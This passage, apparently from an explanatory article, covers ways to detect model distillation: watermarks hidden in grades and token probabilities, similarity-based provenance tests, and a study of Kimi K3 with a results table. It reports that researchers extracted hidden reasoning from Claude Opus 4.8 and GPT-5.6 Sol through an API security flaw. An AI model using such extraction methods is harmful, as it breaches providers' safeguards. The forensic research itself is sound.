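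Ordinary text watermarks also work only if the student trains on the teacher's writing. A student that learns from the paused model's grades receives no marked text, but *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes how to hide a mark in the grades. Students trained on the marked grades picked up detectable habits in how they solved problems and wrote their answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adjusts the teacher's token probabilities so that a mark passes to students. It uses a stand-in for the student because the teacher's owner can't know which model a rival will train.

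### Similarity without a watermark

Older text often has no watermark, and inspectors can then only check whether two models are suspiciously alike. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares a suspect's outputs with those of its possible parent and tests whether they agree more than unrelated models do. Such a test needs only queries to the models, but it misses student models that developers have changed substantially. It can also wrongly flag models that are alike for innocent reasons. For example, two medical models trained independently on similar data may give very similar answers. Asking more questions reduces errors due to chance, but not errors of this kind. The test could make the same mistake about a model whose web training data contained many of the paused model's answers.

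The best-known recent comparison involves Kimi K3, which the US government accused Moonshot of distilling from an Anthropic model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month before Anthropic announced its watermark. In August, according to The Indian Express, researchers from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the research organisation MATS and the security company Snyk published a study of Kimi K3. They had obtained hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a security flaw that the companies have since fixed.

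Their paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), used 30 difficult questions, half of them in science and mathematics. The researchers placed the first 1% of Opus's reasoning at the start of K3's own reasoning and let K3 write the rest, including the whole visible answer. They then measured how many words and short phrases that answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, served as a control. The table gives the average overlap without and with the borrowed opening:

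| Model writing the answer | Source of the opening and comparison answer | Science and mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 → 0.305 | 0.203 → 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 → 0.217 | 0.239 → 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 → 0.359 | 0.263 → 0.272 |

K3's answers moved closer to Opus's on 29 of the 30 questions. Only K3's changes with Opus's reasoning were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Inkling's reasoning had little effect on K3, so K3 doesn't seem to imitate just any model whose reasoning it receives. K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, also predicted passages from Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol much better than Inkling or a DeepSeek model did.

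Without the borrowed opening, Inkling's answers resembled Opus's more closely than K3's did. An inspector who compared only the models' normal answers to these questions would have had more reason to suspect Inkling. A similarity test can therefore point to different models depending on how the inspector asks the questions.

The researchers write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They used few questions, their copies of the hidden reasoning may contain errors, and they couldn't control how the companies running the models configured them. Their significance tests show that the change in K3's answers was probably not due to chance, but do not identify the cause. Estimating a rate of false accusations would require repeating the experiment on many models with known training histories, and this part of the study had only one control.

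Deliberate training on Claude's reasoning would explain the result well. So might a base model trained on public web pages that contained many of Claude's answers, or a dataset that Moonshot bought without knowing its source. An inspector could tell these explanations apart from Moonshot's dataset records, but an outside developer or a foreign government has no right to see them.
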